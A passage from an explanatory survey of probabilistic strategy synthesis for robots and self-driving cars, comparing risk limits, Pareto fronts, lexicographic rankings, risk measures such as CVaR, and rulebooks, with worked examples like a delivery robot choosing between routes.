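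Under a limit, the threshold of 158 minutes per collision is the Lagrange multiplier. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) mentions the usual interpretation of such a multiplier as a price. Raising the limit from 1% to 1.1% permits 0.001 more collisions per delivery and saves about 0.16 minutes (0.001 × 158). An owner who thinks avoiding a collision is worth far more than 158 minutes has therefore set the limit too high.

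A limit also controls risk better than a penalty when conditions change. With a penalty of 200 minutes, congestion on the long route made the robot switch to the riskier one. Under a 1% limit, the robot keeps taking the short route with probability 0.47, however slow the long route becomes. If the long route takes 12 minutes, the average trip rises to 8.2 minutes and the multiplier to 421, but the collision risk stays at 1%.

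The limit covers only one delivery, and as the first section showed, a 1% risk per run grows to 63% over a hundred independent runs. To keep the risk over 100 deliveries at 1%, the robot would need a limit of about 0.01% per delivery, and even the long route is ten times riskier than that. An owner who cares about the whole day should therefore treat the day as a single run. For example, if the limit is a 15% chance of any collision in 100 deliveries, a fixed schedule can include at most three trips by the short route.

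### Seeing all the trade-offs

An owner may not know in advance whether 1% is a sensible limit. A *Pareto front* shows every trade-off in which neither time nor risk can be reduced without increasing the other. For the delivery robot, it is a straight line from 7 minutes at 0.1% to 4 minutes at 2%. Its ends are the two routes, and the points between them are mixtures of the two.

The front also shows whether a new option is useful. A third route that takes 6 minutes with a 1.2% risk would not help, because a mixture of the existing routes averages 5.3 minutes at the same risk. If the third route instead took 5 minutes with a 1% risk, it would be useful, and under a 1% limit the robot could take it every time without randomising.

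Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, explain how to do this for missions in temporal logic. The synthesiser forms a product MDP as before, but with one automaton for each formula. It then finds the groups of states where the robot can remain forever while satisfying some of the formulas, and adds a final state for each combination. This leaves a set of reachability requirements that a linear programme can solve together. A later method based on value iteration is considerably faster.

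Their example is a robot on a grid of six cells. It should avoid a hazard with probability at least 0.7 and, subject to that, maximise its chance of visiting a goal cell again and again. If the robot always goes south from its starting cell, it avoids the hazard with probability 0.9 but achieves the goal with probability only 0.15. If it always goes east, it achieves the goal with probability 0.5 but is certain to enter the hazard. The best strategy is to go east with probability about 0.32 each time the robot is in the starting cell, which achieves the goal with probability about 0.23.

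Separate requirements for reaching the goal and avoiding the hazard do not ensure that a successful run is also safe, because the robot in this model survives the hazard and can carry on to the goal. Under the best strategy, it reaches the goal through the hazard in 15% of runs and without the hazard in only about 8%. An engineer who wants both in the same run has to put them into one formula, and the highest probability of satisfying that formula is 10%.

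*Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a case study for the model checker PRISM, applies the method to a drone that photographs points on a road network. A human operator judges each picture, and the drone has to wait and take another if the first is poor. The operator's accuracy depends on workload and fatigue. At some points the operator also chooses the next road, with fixed probabilities, and may send the drone towards a restricted zone.

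The query asks for the Pareto front between expected mission time and the expected number of moves in restricted zones:

`multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], R{"ROZ"}min=? [ C ])`

This is the fourth meaning of "safe" from the first section, so a point on the front doesn't show how violations are distributed across missions.

A second version treats the operator as an opponent whose choice of road has no known probability, except that the operator leaves the choice to the drone with a set probability. The published code for this version mistakenly counts both outcomes of the picture check as good when the operator is tired and busy, so an operator in that state never rejects a picture. The first version has the correct line. A synthesiser would accept either line, but the error would make some missions look faster than they should.

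### Several limits against an opponent

Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, extend the approach to games and test it on a self-driving car in English villages. Their model follows the rules of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for autonomous cars. On each stretch of road, chance selects up to two possible hazards, the environment picks one of them, and the car chooses a reaction. Each reaction has its own chance of an accident:

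| Hazard | Reaction | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | brake | 1% |
| Pedestrian | change lane | 3% |
| Pedestrian | honk | 4% |
| Traffic jam | honk | 1% |
| Traffic jam | U-turn | 2% |
| Obstacle | change lane or U-turn | 2% |

The car has three objectives: to reach its destination, to avoid accidents, and to drive on good roads. Value iteration now keeps a set of points for each state instead of a single number. Each point is a combination of results that the car can guarantee from there, such as a 0.8 chance of arriving, a 0.9 chance of no accident and a road quality of 5. The sets change in a different way for each kind of state:

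- Where the car chooses, it can guarantee any point that one of the next states offers, and any mixture of such points.
- Where the environment chooses, the car can guarantee only the points that all the next states have in common.
- Where chance decides, the synthesiser averages the sets, weighted by probability.

The number of corners in a set can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so Chen and colleagues round the corners' coordinates down, which never overstates what the car can achieve. They make the rounding finer as the calculation proceeds.

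The strategy stores one of these points in memory as its current target. After each move it picks a new target, sometimes at random, so that the average target never falls below what it still has to achieve. Without random updates to its memory, a strategy might need infinite memory to do as well.

Chen and colleagues synthesised strategies for two villages, Charlton-on-Otmoor (501 states) and Islip (1,527 states). The targets were a 0.7 probability of arriving, a 0.7 probability of no accident and a road quality of 6. In Islip, the car sometimes takes roads that lead away from its destination. The researchers explain that this happens because the strategy trades the three objectives against each other and does not treat arrival as a strict requirement.

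The targets illustrate the method and would be far too low for a real car, since they permit an accident on three trips out of ten. In Chen and colleagues' model, an illegal reaction, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road, ends the run but does not count as an accident, so the car can avoid the risk of an accident by breaking a traffic rule. Only the other two objectives discourage this, because a run that ends early brings the car no closer to its destination and adds no more road quality.

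Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche (2016), in *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, note that synthesising a strategy for a large system as a whole may be computationally infeasible. They instead synthesise a strategy for each component and use proof rules to show that the components together meet the overall requirement.

### An evacuation robot

*FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) applies a probability limit to a robot that helps people leave a building in an emergency. When the robot finds someone who has fallen, it can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a first responder. Survivors may refuse, and first responders are scarce. A predictor estimates how likely a survivor is to help, based on signs that the survivor sees the victim as part of their own group.

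The robot needs a strategy that will

minimise E[cost] subject to P(reach G with cost ≤ B) ≥ p

G is the safety goal, such as help reaching the fallen person. B is the highest acceptable value of a measure such as response time, and p is the required probability. Uppaal Stratego computes the strategy and estimates the probability by simulation, so the guarantee is statistical. Lestingi and colleagues give no value of p for their experiments, so it is hard to tell how often a limit affected the robot's choice.

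They ran 4,000 simulations in IMPACT+, a separate evacuation simulator. They compared their robot with three simple rules and with IDEA, an earlier system that chooses actions by game theory and offers no safety guarantee. The first setting varied from 150 to 700 evacuees and from 1 to 30 first responders. The second had 800 evacuees and only 9 first responders.

| Measure and comparison | Size of difference, varied setting | Size of difference, 800 evacuees |
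|---|---|---|
| Evacuation time, no robot | small | large |
| Evacuation time, always call a responder | not significant | not significant |
| Evacuation time, always ask a survivor | negligible | medium |
| Evacuation time, IDEA | negligible | small |
| Responder calls, always call a responder | negligible | medium |
| Responder calls, IDEA | negligible | medium |

The method therefore makes little difference in ordinary conditions and helps mainly when responders are scarce. In that case, evacuation takes as long as it does under the rule that always calls a responder, but the robot makes fewer calls.

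The team also tested whether the model could predict that help would arrive in time. Precision is the share of predicted successes that occurred, and recall is the share of actual successes that the model predicted. With a time bound of 5, precision was 93.2% and recall was 94.0% in the first setting, and they were 96.7% and 96.9% in the second. With a bound of 10, precision was at least 99% and recall was 100%.

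A precision of 93.2% means about one in fifteen predictions of timely help was wrong. The results for the longer bound are hard to interpret without knowing how often help arrived in time. If it nearly always did, a model that always predicted success would score about as well. The predictor also learned from 100 runs of the same simulator, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict real people. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that people in real emergencies may behave differently.

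In a second set of experiments, one survivor could help only one of two victims, one of whom was a child. When the only requirement was to complete a rescue, the synthesised strategy saved time but did not consistently improve the child's chances over random choices. Adding a safety goal that prioritised the child substantially raised the probability of rescuing the child, but the rescue took slightly longer. In a larger test with five survivors and five victims, the strategy made fewer calls to first responders than random choices did, with a similar probability of finishing on time. Computing a strategy took about 2.25 seconds on average in the largest cases and under half a second with one or two people.

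The weak point is the last step, where Lestingi and colleagues always execute the most probable action, although the strategy may assign a probability to each one. This can break a limit that the strategy itself meets. With a 1.5% collision limit, the delivery robot should take the short route with probability 0.014/0.019, or about 0.74. Always choosing the more probable route would mean taking the short one every time, at a risk of 2%. With a 1% limit, the long route is slightly more probable, so the robot would always take it, which is safe but slow. Drawing the action at random with the strategy's probabilities would fix both problems.

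### Reckless in one branch, careful in another

Randomising illustrates a more general objection to limits on averages, which is that individual trips can be riskier than the limit. Once the delivery robot has tossed its coin, the risk of the trip is either 2% or 0.1%, not the average of 1%. A pedestrian on the short route is not made safer by the chance that the robot could have gone the other way.

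The same thing can happen without a coin. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky. Rocks damage the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. Before the rover commits to a tunnel, a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports whether tunnel A is rocky.

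If the sensor reports rocks, the chance of rocks rises to 80% and the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. If it reports none, the expected cost falls to 2. The two reports are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an average cost of exactly 5, and this is the optimal strategy. In half of all runs, the rover enters tunnel A when its expected cost is well above the limit, even though a safer tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

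Replanning can lower the expected reward. Suppose the rover computes a new strategy after the sensor reports rocks, with the same limit of 5. Tunnel A is now over the limit, so the rover switches to tunnel B. In a simplified version of the example, the expected reward is 12 for the original strategy and 10 for choosing tunnel B from the start. A rover that sets out for tunnel A and then replans has a lower expected reward than either, because setting out for tunnel A made sense only if the rover was going to keep to its original strategy.

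This breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, the idea that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any state the agent reaches. Haviv described an example with the opposite effect in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). In the account by Chong and colleagues, a machine must spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 0.5, it enters a part of the model where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it can earn $10 per step, or earn $20 per step while spending 10% of its time in bad states.

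If the machine chose the $20 option, its overall chance of harm would be 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which is over the limit, so it has to choose $10. A machine that started in y would choose $20, because 10% is under the limit. The first machine has to be more careful in y because it could have reached the other state, where the chance of harm is 20%, even though that risk has passed.

Chong and colleagues reply that the strategy is still optimal in y, but for a limit of 5%, because the unlucky branch has used up part of the original allowance. A planner that carries the remaining limit forward can replan without contradicting its earlier plan, much as the car in the village stores its current target. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, since the machine's decision still depends on events that can no longer happen. They also conclude that constraints should apply only to things the agent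 can control.

Whether the rover's behaviour is a fault depends on why the limit exists. An average limit suits someone who sends out a hundred rovers and cares only about the total number of damaged wheels, because letting some rovers take large risks earns the most reward for a given amount of damage. It is unsuitable when the harm falls on particular people, or when someone has to justify each decision with the information available at the time.

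### Limits that hold along the way

One alternative is to limit every run instead of the average over runs. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, require the long-run average cost to stay below a set value with probability 1. Haviv reports that models with such constraints do not violate Bellman's principle. These constraints suit quantities that even out over a long mission, such as energy use per hour. For a single collision, such a constraint amounts to an absolute ban, which would keep the delivery robot at its depot.

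Ho and colleagues propose a compromise. After every sequence of actions and observations that can occur, the strategy must satisfy

expected cost of the actions so far + expected cost still to come ≤ limit

The rover can then no longer enter tunnel A after a report of rocks. It may still be damaged, because the limit applies to expected costs and the sensor is sometimes wrong. Under this rule, if at least one strategy meets the limit, there is always an optimal strategy that doesn't randomise. The delivery robot would have to take the long route every time, because its expected number of collisions rises to 0.02 as soon as it chooses the short one. Deliveries would take 1.4 minutes longer on average than with the mixture.

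In tests by Ho and colleagues, self-destructive behaviour was common under ordinary average limits, while their own strategies avoided it and earned competitive rewards. But their rule can be impossible to satisfy where bad luck alone pushes the chance of harm above the limit. In Haviv's example, the machine cannot reduce that chance below 20% in the unlucky branch, so no strategy would meet a 12.5% limit there.

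An engineer can also place one probability requirement inside another. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, give an algorithm for a language of such requirements called CPCTL. A typical one is

P≥0.9[G P≥0.6[¬danger W goal]]

The operator W is a weaker form of "until" that also holds if the robot never reaches the goal but stays out of danger forever. The inner part is true in a state if the robot has at least a 60% chance of staying out of danger from there. The whole formula requires a 90% chance that the robot never enters a state where the inner part is false. This limits the chance that the robot gets into a situation that is too risky, even if it later escapes unharmed.

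The strategy with the lowest overall risk may fail such a requirement. In one example, both probabilities must be at least 7/12, or about 0.58. The lowest-risk strategy avoids danger with probability 3/4, but half of its runs pass through a state from which the chance of avoiding danger is too low. Another strategy has a higher overall risk but satisfies the requirement because it avoids such states with probability 2/3.

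The algorithm is again a form of value iteration that keeps a set of achievable combinations for each state. A combination records which parts of the formula are true and the probabilities that the strategy still has to achieve. The algorithm starts from what the robot can achieve with certainty and works outwards, so every combination it finds is achieved by some strategy.

Ohlmann and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually finds a strategy if one exists that meets every limit with a little to spare. The proof doesn't cover limits that a strategy can only just meet. If no strategy meets the limits, the procedure as printed never stops, because its loop ends only when it finds one.

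The experiments are small. A robot crosses a slippery 7 by 7 grid with a wall down the middle, and then a 9 by 10 grid whose wall has a gap. On the first grid, the best strategy for the nested requirement uses the corridor to the right of the wall. Compared with the left corridor, this gives the robot a higher average chance of reaching a dangerous edge but a lower chance of getting into a high-risk position. An engineer has to decide which risk matters more. The language covers only safety, so the mission needs a separate objective.

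### Measuring the worst cases

All these limits count harm or average it. When harm varies in severity, an engineer may want to limit the worst outcomes directly. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, define three common measures for this. For a harm X and a small fraction ε, such as 5%:

- *Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest number that X stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε.
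- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of X over the worst fraction ε of outcomes.
- *Entropic value at risk* (EVaR) is a more cautious upper bound that gives extra weight to extreme outcomes.

The formulas for the last two are

CVaR = minimum over z of z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / ε

EVaR = minimum over z > 0 of (1/z) × ln(E[e^(zX)] / ε)

For the two strategies from the first section that both average 0.5 violations per run, the measures with ε = 5% are:

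| Measure | One violation in half of runs | Fifty violations in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| VaR | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR | 1 | 10 |
| EVaR | 1 | about 38 |

The disaster does not affect VaR, because it happens in fewer than 5% of runs. CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of runs. These are the 1% of runs with fifty violations and another 4% with none, so CVaR is ten.

VaR can also mislead when an engineer adds up risks. Suppose two independent machines each have a 4% chance of causing one accident. The VaR at 5% is 0 for each machine, but the chance that at least one has an accident is 7.8%, so the VaR for the pair is 1. CVaR and EVaR are *coherent* measures, which requires, among other conditions, that the risk of a combination cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks. The CVaR is 0.8 for each machine and about 1.03 for the pair.

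CVaR adds little when a harm can happen at most once. If a collision ends the run and its probability is below ε, the CVaR of the number of collisions at level ε is that probability divided by ε. A limit of 0.2 on the CVaR at 5% is then the same as a 1% limit on the probability of collision. CVaR becomes useful when the engineer scores a low-speed bump and a serious crash differently.

CVaR makes planning harder. The term max(X − z, 0) depends on the total harm in a run, so the synthesiser has to include the running total in the state, much as unrolling includes a battery's charge. It also has to search for the best z, solving a planning problem for each value it tries. A CVaR limit set at the start has the same problem with replanning as an average limit, because the worst 5% of runs at the start may not be the worst 5% of those still possible later.

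Estimating these measures also takes many test runs. Akella and colleagues show that the largest value in N independent runs is at least as high as the VaR with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Reaching 95% confidence takes 59 runs when ε is 5%, 299 when it is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%.

To bound an average or a CVaR, the engineer also needs to know the worst possible harm. Suppose a run can contain at most 50 violations, and 299 test runs contain none. With 95% confidence, the average is then at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the CVaR at 5% is at most 0.5/0.05 = 10. After only 59 clean runs, the limit on the CVaR is 50, which is no lower than the maximum assumed before testing.

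## What should happen when the mission and the safety rules cannot both be met?

Most of the synthesisers described so far return either a strategy that meets the whole specification or a message that none exists. An engineer can act on that message during design, for instance by moving a charger or widening a corridor, but it is of little use to a machine already in operation. A car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when another vehicle appears 12 metres ahead will do something in the next second, whether or not any option satisfies its rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, therefore specify the behaviour of self-driving cars with "no concept of infeasibility", so that a car has to pick the least bad outcome when every outcome is bad.

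Researchers have defined the "least bad" strategy in different ways. Some assign a penalty to each violation, some rank the goals in strict order of priority, and some guarantee as many goals as the environment allows.

### Carpets and slippers

*This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) describes a user who tells a robot to stay off the carpets until it reaches the slippers (¬carpet U slippers). The slippers lie beyond a carpet, so no plan can satisfy this instruction. The paper criticizes planners based on temporal logic as too rigid, because they return a plan only if it satisfies the entire specification. Ali and colleagues cite the paper for nearly the opposite criticism, that synthesis falls short on safety.

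The user gives the carpet a penalty of 1 and the slippers a penalty of 10. An ordinary automaton for this mission has three states, "under way", "done" and "failed", and the label "carpet" moves it from "under way" to "failed". The *weighted automaton* has the same states but allows substitutions. When the robot meets one set of labels, the planner may feed the automaton a different set, for a penalty equal to the sum of the penalties of the labels that appear in only one of the two sets.

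| Behaviour | Labels the robot meets | Labels the automaton reads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross one carpet | none, carpet, none, slippers | none, none, none, slippers | 1 |
| Stay put | none | slippers | 10 |

The planner combines this automaton with the map, as in a product MDP, and searches for the path to "done" with the lowest total weight. In this example, that path crosses one carpet. The substitutions add no states to the automaton, so the search still runs in polynomial time. In an office case study, it took seconds.

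The calculation doesn't include the reason the user wants the robot off the carpet. If the carpet were a walkway where people are working, the robot would still cross it, and it would cross up to nine such walkways to fetch the slippers. Raising the penalty for crossing a walkway to 11 would keep the robot off, but only until someone adds a second item worth 10 on the far side. The delivery robot's collision penalty had the same weakness. To prevent this, the penalty for a single violation has to exceed the combined value of all the mission's goals.

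The method records a new label only when the label changes, so a robot that parks on the walkway for an hour receives the same penalty as one that drives straight across. Lahijanian and colleagues also offer an alternative in which the penalty for each substitution equals the highest penalty among its labels, so a robot that breaks a serious rule could break a minor one at the same moment with no added penalty.

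### Ranking the goals

A lexicographic order ranks the goals without giving them numerical weights. The strategy must be optimal for the first goal, and the second goal only breaks ties. *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute such strategies in games with both chance and an opponent. The algorithm solves the game for the first goal alone, deletes every action that is not optimal for it, and then solves what remains for the next goal.

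Deleting actions alone isn't enough. Suppose the delivery robot's first goal is to deliver and its second is never to collide. Waiting one more minute at the depot leaves its best chance of delivery at 0.999, so that action isn't deleted. To meet the second goal, the robot would then wait forever. To prevent this, Chatterjee and colleagues add another kind of objective, which requires the strategy to reach one of a set of final states, each with a score.

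The resulting strategies are deterministic and only need to track which goals the machine has already met or broken. Ranking the goals also makes the problem easier. With a fixed number of ranked goals, the known complexity bound is the same as for a single goal. For several unranked reachability goals in a stochastic game, it was still unknown in 2023 whether any algorithm can always decide which combinations of probabilities a player can guarantee.

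However, ranking safety strictly first keeps the delivery robot at its depot permanently, just as an absolute ban did. Both routes carry some risk (0.1% for the long one, 2% for the short one), so the first round eliminates them before delivery is considered. If delivery is ranked first instead, the robot always takes the long route, which has the highest chance of success.

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, put the mission first and add a goal for cases where the robot can complete only part of it. Their method asks three questions in order:

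- What is the highest probability *p* of completing the mission?
- Among strategies that achieve *p*, what is the highest expected progress *r*?
- Among strategies that achieve both *p* and *r*, which has the lowest expected cost?

To measure progress, the method gives each automaton state a distance from completion. This is roughly the number of steps left, where a step counts for less if many different labels would trigger it. Progress is the reduction in this distance, counted only if the automaton cannot return to the earlier state. The method stops adding up costs once no further progress is possible, which keeps the expected cost finite.

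In one example, a robot must visit three rooms in an office without blocking a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9. One direct passage leaves the robot at the fire exit 20% of the time, so the strategy sends it on a detour. If a door is closed, the robot goes on to the nearest unvisited room. It completes the mission with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. Successful runs take 13.8 minutes on average and failed ones 6.4, because a robot that finds doors closed travels less. Computing the strategy took about nine minutes, including only one second to answer the first question.

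The method doesn't put safety first, although the robot avoids the fire exit in this example. A closed door and a blocked fire exit both count as an incomplete mission. If the risky passage were the only way to the rooms, the robot would take it, because an 80% chance of getting through is better than none. The formula also bans the fire exit only until the robot has visited all three rooms, although according to the text the robot should always avoid it. A co-safe mission must be complete after a finite run, so it cannot include a rule that lasts forever.

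### A tolerance for the first goal

A small tolerance lets the delivery robot leave its depot. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) add a tolerance called slack to a ranking of goals. Wray and Zilberstein explain in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* that slack means accepting slightly less than the best value for a higher goal in order to improve a lower one. Their driving example minimises time on the road while maximising the time the car drives itself.

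Suppose the delivery robot's first priority is avoiding collisions, with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, followed by delivery and then time. The lowest possible collision risk is 0, so every strategy with a risk of up to 0.1% remains available. Taking the long route every time is the best of these for delivery, so the robot sets out.

Raising the tolerance to 2 points would allow the short route, but the robot would still take the long one, because delivery is the next priority and the long route succeeds more often. Time would affect the choice only if delivery also had a tolerance.

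A tolerance limits how far the probability of harm can rise above the lowest achievable value, whereas an ordinary limit is measured from zero. Suppose a fire forces the robot to leave the depot, and even the safest way out has a 5% risk of a collision. A 1% limit would rule out every strategy, while a tolerance of 1 percentage point would allow any risk up to 6%. A tolerance therefore always allows at least one strategy, but it does not cap the risk at a fixed level.

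### Guaranteeing what the environment allows

The methods so far either ignore uncertainty or require known probabilities. Other researchers treat the environment as unpredictable and study what the machine can still guarantee. At any point in a run, a goal may be achievable whatever the environment does, achievable only if the environment cooperates, or unachievable. A *best-effort* strategy guarantees the goal when possible and otherwise avoids needlessly ruling it out. Such a strategy always exists, even when no strategy can guarantee success.

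De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, extend this idea to a series of goals, each stricter than the one before. (LTLf is a version of LTL for runs that end.) In their example, a cleaning robot starts in Office A of a circular building. It can always reach Office D through the other offices, but two labs lie behind gates that the building manager may close at any time. The goals have three tiers:

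1. Clean Office D.
2. Clean Office D and Lab II.
3. Clean Lab II first and then Office D.

A robot that heads for the lab first might get locked in and never clean Office D. The strategy therefore gives up the third tier and sends the robot through the offices to clean Office D, then on to Lab II if the gates are open. A best-effort strategy for the first tier alone might stop the robot in Office D, and one for the second tier alone might send it to the lab first, where it would get stuck. The extra computing time grows only with the square of the number of tiers.

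The method gives odd results when safety is one of the tiers. Suppose the delivery robot's first tier is to finish the day without a collision, and its second is to also deliver the parcel. (A plain "no collision" tier would be too weak, since the robot could satisfy it by ending its run at once.) If waiting at the depot is certain to be safe, the robot waits, as it would under an absolute ban. But if a forklift might hit it even there, the robot can guarantee neither tier, and by definition its strategy aims for the highest tier that is still possible, which includes delivery. It may take either route, because the method ignores probabilities and treats a 2% risk the same as a 0.1% risk.

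Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, drop the requirement that each goal include the previous one. In their example, a robot would like to visit five rooms. One path is certain to lead to Room 1. On another path, the environment sets a switch that lets the robot visit either Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. What counts as the best strategy depends on what the user values:

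- *Max-guarantee* synthesis counts only goals that the robot can name in advance, so the robot goes to Room 1.
- *Max-observation* synthesis counts the goals achieved by the end of the run, so the robot heads for the switch and is sure of two rooms without knowing which.
- *Incremental* max-observation synthesis also takes advantage of good luck on the way. If the robot has visited Room 2 and can now be certain of reaching Rooms 4 and 5, it goes there instead of to Room 3, and visits three rooms in total.

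The researchers tested the methods on 1,145 specifications for which an ordinary synthesiser reports that no strategy exists. Within five minutes per problem, max-guarantee synthesis solved 1,060 and the faster form of the incremental method solved 1,008. Max-observation guaranteed a higher total than max-guarantee in only 16 cases, so observing the environment rarely helped on these problems. However, the researchers created the individual goals by splitting up existing specifications, and observation might help more often in tasks with real alternatives.

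Users can give the goals different weights. With equal weights, "stay out of the workshop while people are there" counts the same as any other goal, so a strategy could break it to visit two more rooms. Cao and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this. The user lists the goals that the strategy must guarantee, and the synthesiser maximises the rest subject to those guarantees.

### Rulebooks for cars

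Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy developed a system that uses a *rulebook*, a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, and a rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A car that cannot avoid hitting someone therefore still brakes, because a slower impact breaks the rule less badly.

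Rules that protect human safety rank highest, and those for comfort and progress rank lowest. The ranking may leave some pairs of rules for developers to order. For example, when the car overtakes a parked vehicle, it crosses the lane marking if clearance has priority, and squeezes past within its lane if lane keeping does. In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

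A strict ranking with safety first kept the delivery robot at its depot, but these cars still drive, probably because a rulebook compares outcomes rather than probabilities. On an ordinary road, the planner predicts no collision on any sensible path, so these paths all score 0 on the safety rules and the lower-ranked rules decide between them. The ranking is workable only because the scores leave out small risks.

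*Rulebooks* also need a method for finding the best path. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) relaxes the rules step by step according to their priority. In its example, avoiding collisions comes first, lane keeping and the speed limit share second place, and comfort comes last.

In one of nuTonomy's tests, the car's choice depended on how its safety rules ranked collisions. The planner was given false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 9.5²/(2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 metres, to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions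 that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, which protects the operator from liability but makes the impact faster.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) compared a rulebook of 19 driving rules, sorted into seven groups, with people's choices between pairs of possible trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the majority preference 80.9% of the time, nearly as often as the median individual, who agreed with it about 84% of the time. They could not test the rules on progress and comfort with their data, so the result doesn't show whether people would rank safety above arriving sooner.

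People also seem to rank the rules differently in different situations. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving to keep a distance above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%, though the team appears to have tuned and scored each order on the same judgements, which can only raise the figure. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) addresses the planning side of this problem, where an agent passes through several contexts, each with its own ranking.

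Chang and colleagues then simulated two driving programs, one based on hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning, in 227 scenarios. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of runs broke at least one rule. These figures include runs that broke only a comfort rule. A second score weights each broken rule by 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, so one violation outweighs all the lower rules combined. On this score, scaled from 0 to 1, the hand-written program did slightly better in common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists (0.127 against 0.134) and much worse in near-accidents without them (0.470 against 0.252).

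These weights are penalties, like those for the carpet and the slippers. Ranking yes-or-no rules is equivalent to giving each rule a penalty larger than the sum of the penalties for all the rules below it.

### Should software trade safety at all?

Many safety rules are only a means of preventing harm, and following them rigidly can cause it. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. Almost everyone would want the car to break the lane rule there. They also suggest that an ambulance on duty might put progress above some road rules and drive against traffic. When a collision is unavoidable, software that doesn't rank harms still causes one of them, but nobody has chosen which.

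The same flexibility can be used for much weaker reasons. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. The people exposed to such a decision usually have no say in how the priorities are ranked. Censi and colleagues argue that the priorities for safety and liability should come from regulation after an informed public debate, not from engineers.

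There is also a practical reason for software to return no strategy when none is safe. If a warehouse robot always finds a least bad option, nobody may notice that the layout forces it to endanger people every day. A message that no safe strategy exists would at least prompt someone to change the layout.

Engineers can let software trade off most goals while keeping certain rules fixed. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) does this for missions that a robot learns from demonstrations. In its example, an underwater robot should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while staying clear of coral reefs. The learning algorithm builds an automaton from recorded missions and merges similar states so that it generalises to sequences nobody demonstrated. Some merges could let the robot enter the reef, so the algorithm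 enforces the safety rules throughout the merging, and the finished automaton contains no behaviour that breaks them.

The learned automaton also assigns each way of completing the mission a probability, a measure of what the demonstrators preferred. The synthesiser then computes a Pareto front between that preference and the resources the robot uses, such as energy, treating the fish as an opponent. Every strategy on the front completes the mission and respects the safety rules, so the user can trade energy against preference without putting the reef at risk. The demonstrations alone don't show whether the robot avoided a place because it was dangerous or because it was out of the way, so someone still has to write the hazards down as rules.

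Whether fixed rules are enough depends largely on whether the machine can stop safely. The delivery robot can wait at its depot and report that every route carries some risk, and its owner can then decide whether a 0.1% risk is acceptable. Its software never has to weigh a collision against a late parcel. A car in moving traffic cannot wait for an answer, so someone has to decide before the trip which harms it should avoid first.

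## Do the guarantees survive when the model is wrong, incomplete or out of date?

Under a 1% limit, the delivery robot takes the short route on 47% of its trips, because that route has a 2% chance of a collision in the model. If the true chance is 4%, the robot's overall risk is 1.9%, nearly twice the limit. The synthesiser cannot detect the error because it works only from the model.

A guarantee that something will never happen, such as a robot running out of charge, holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as the model includes every possible outcome. A guarantee that limits the probability of harm can fail if those probabilities are wrong. Both kinds can also fail if the robot is mistaken about which state it is in, or if the world changes after the strategy has been synthesised.

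### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

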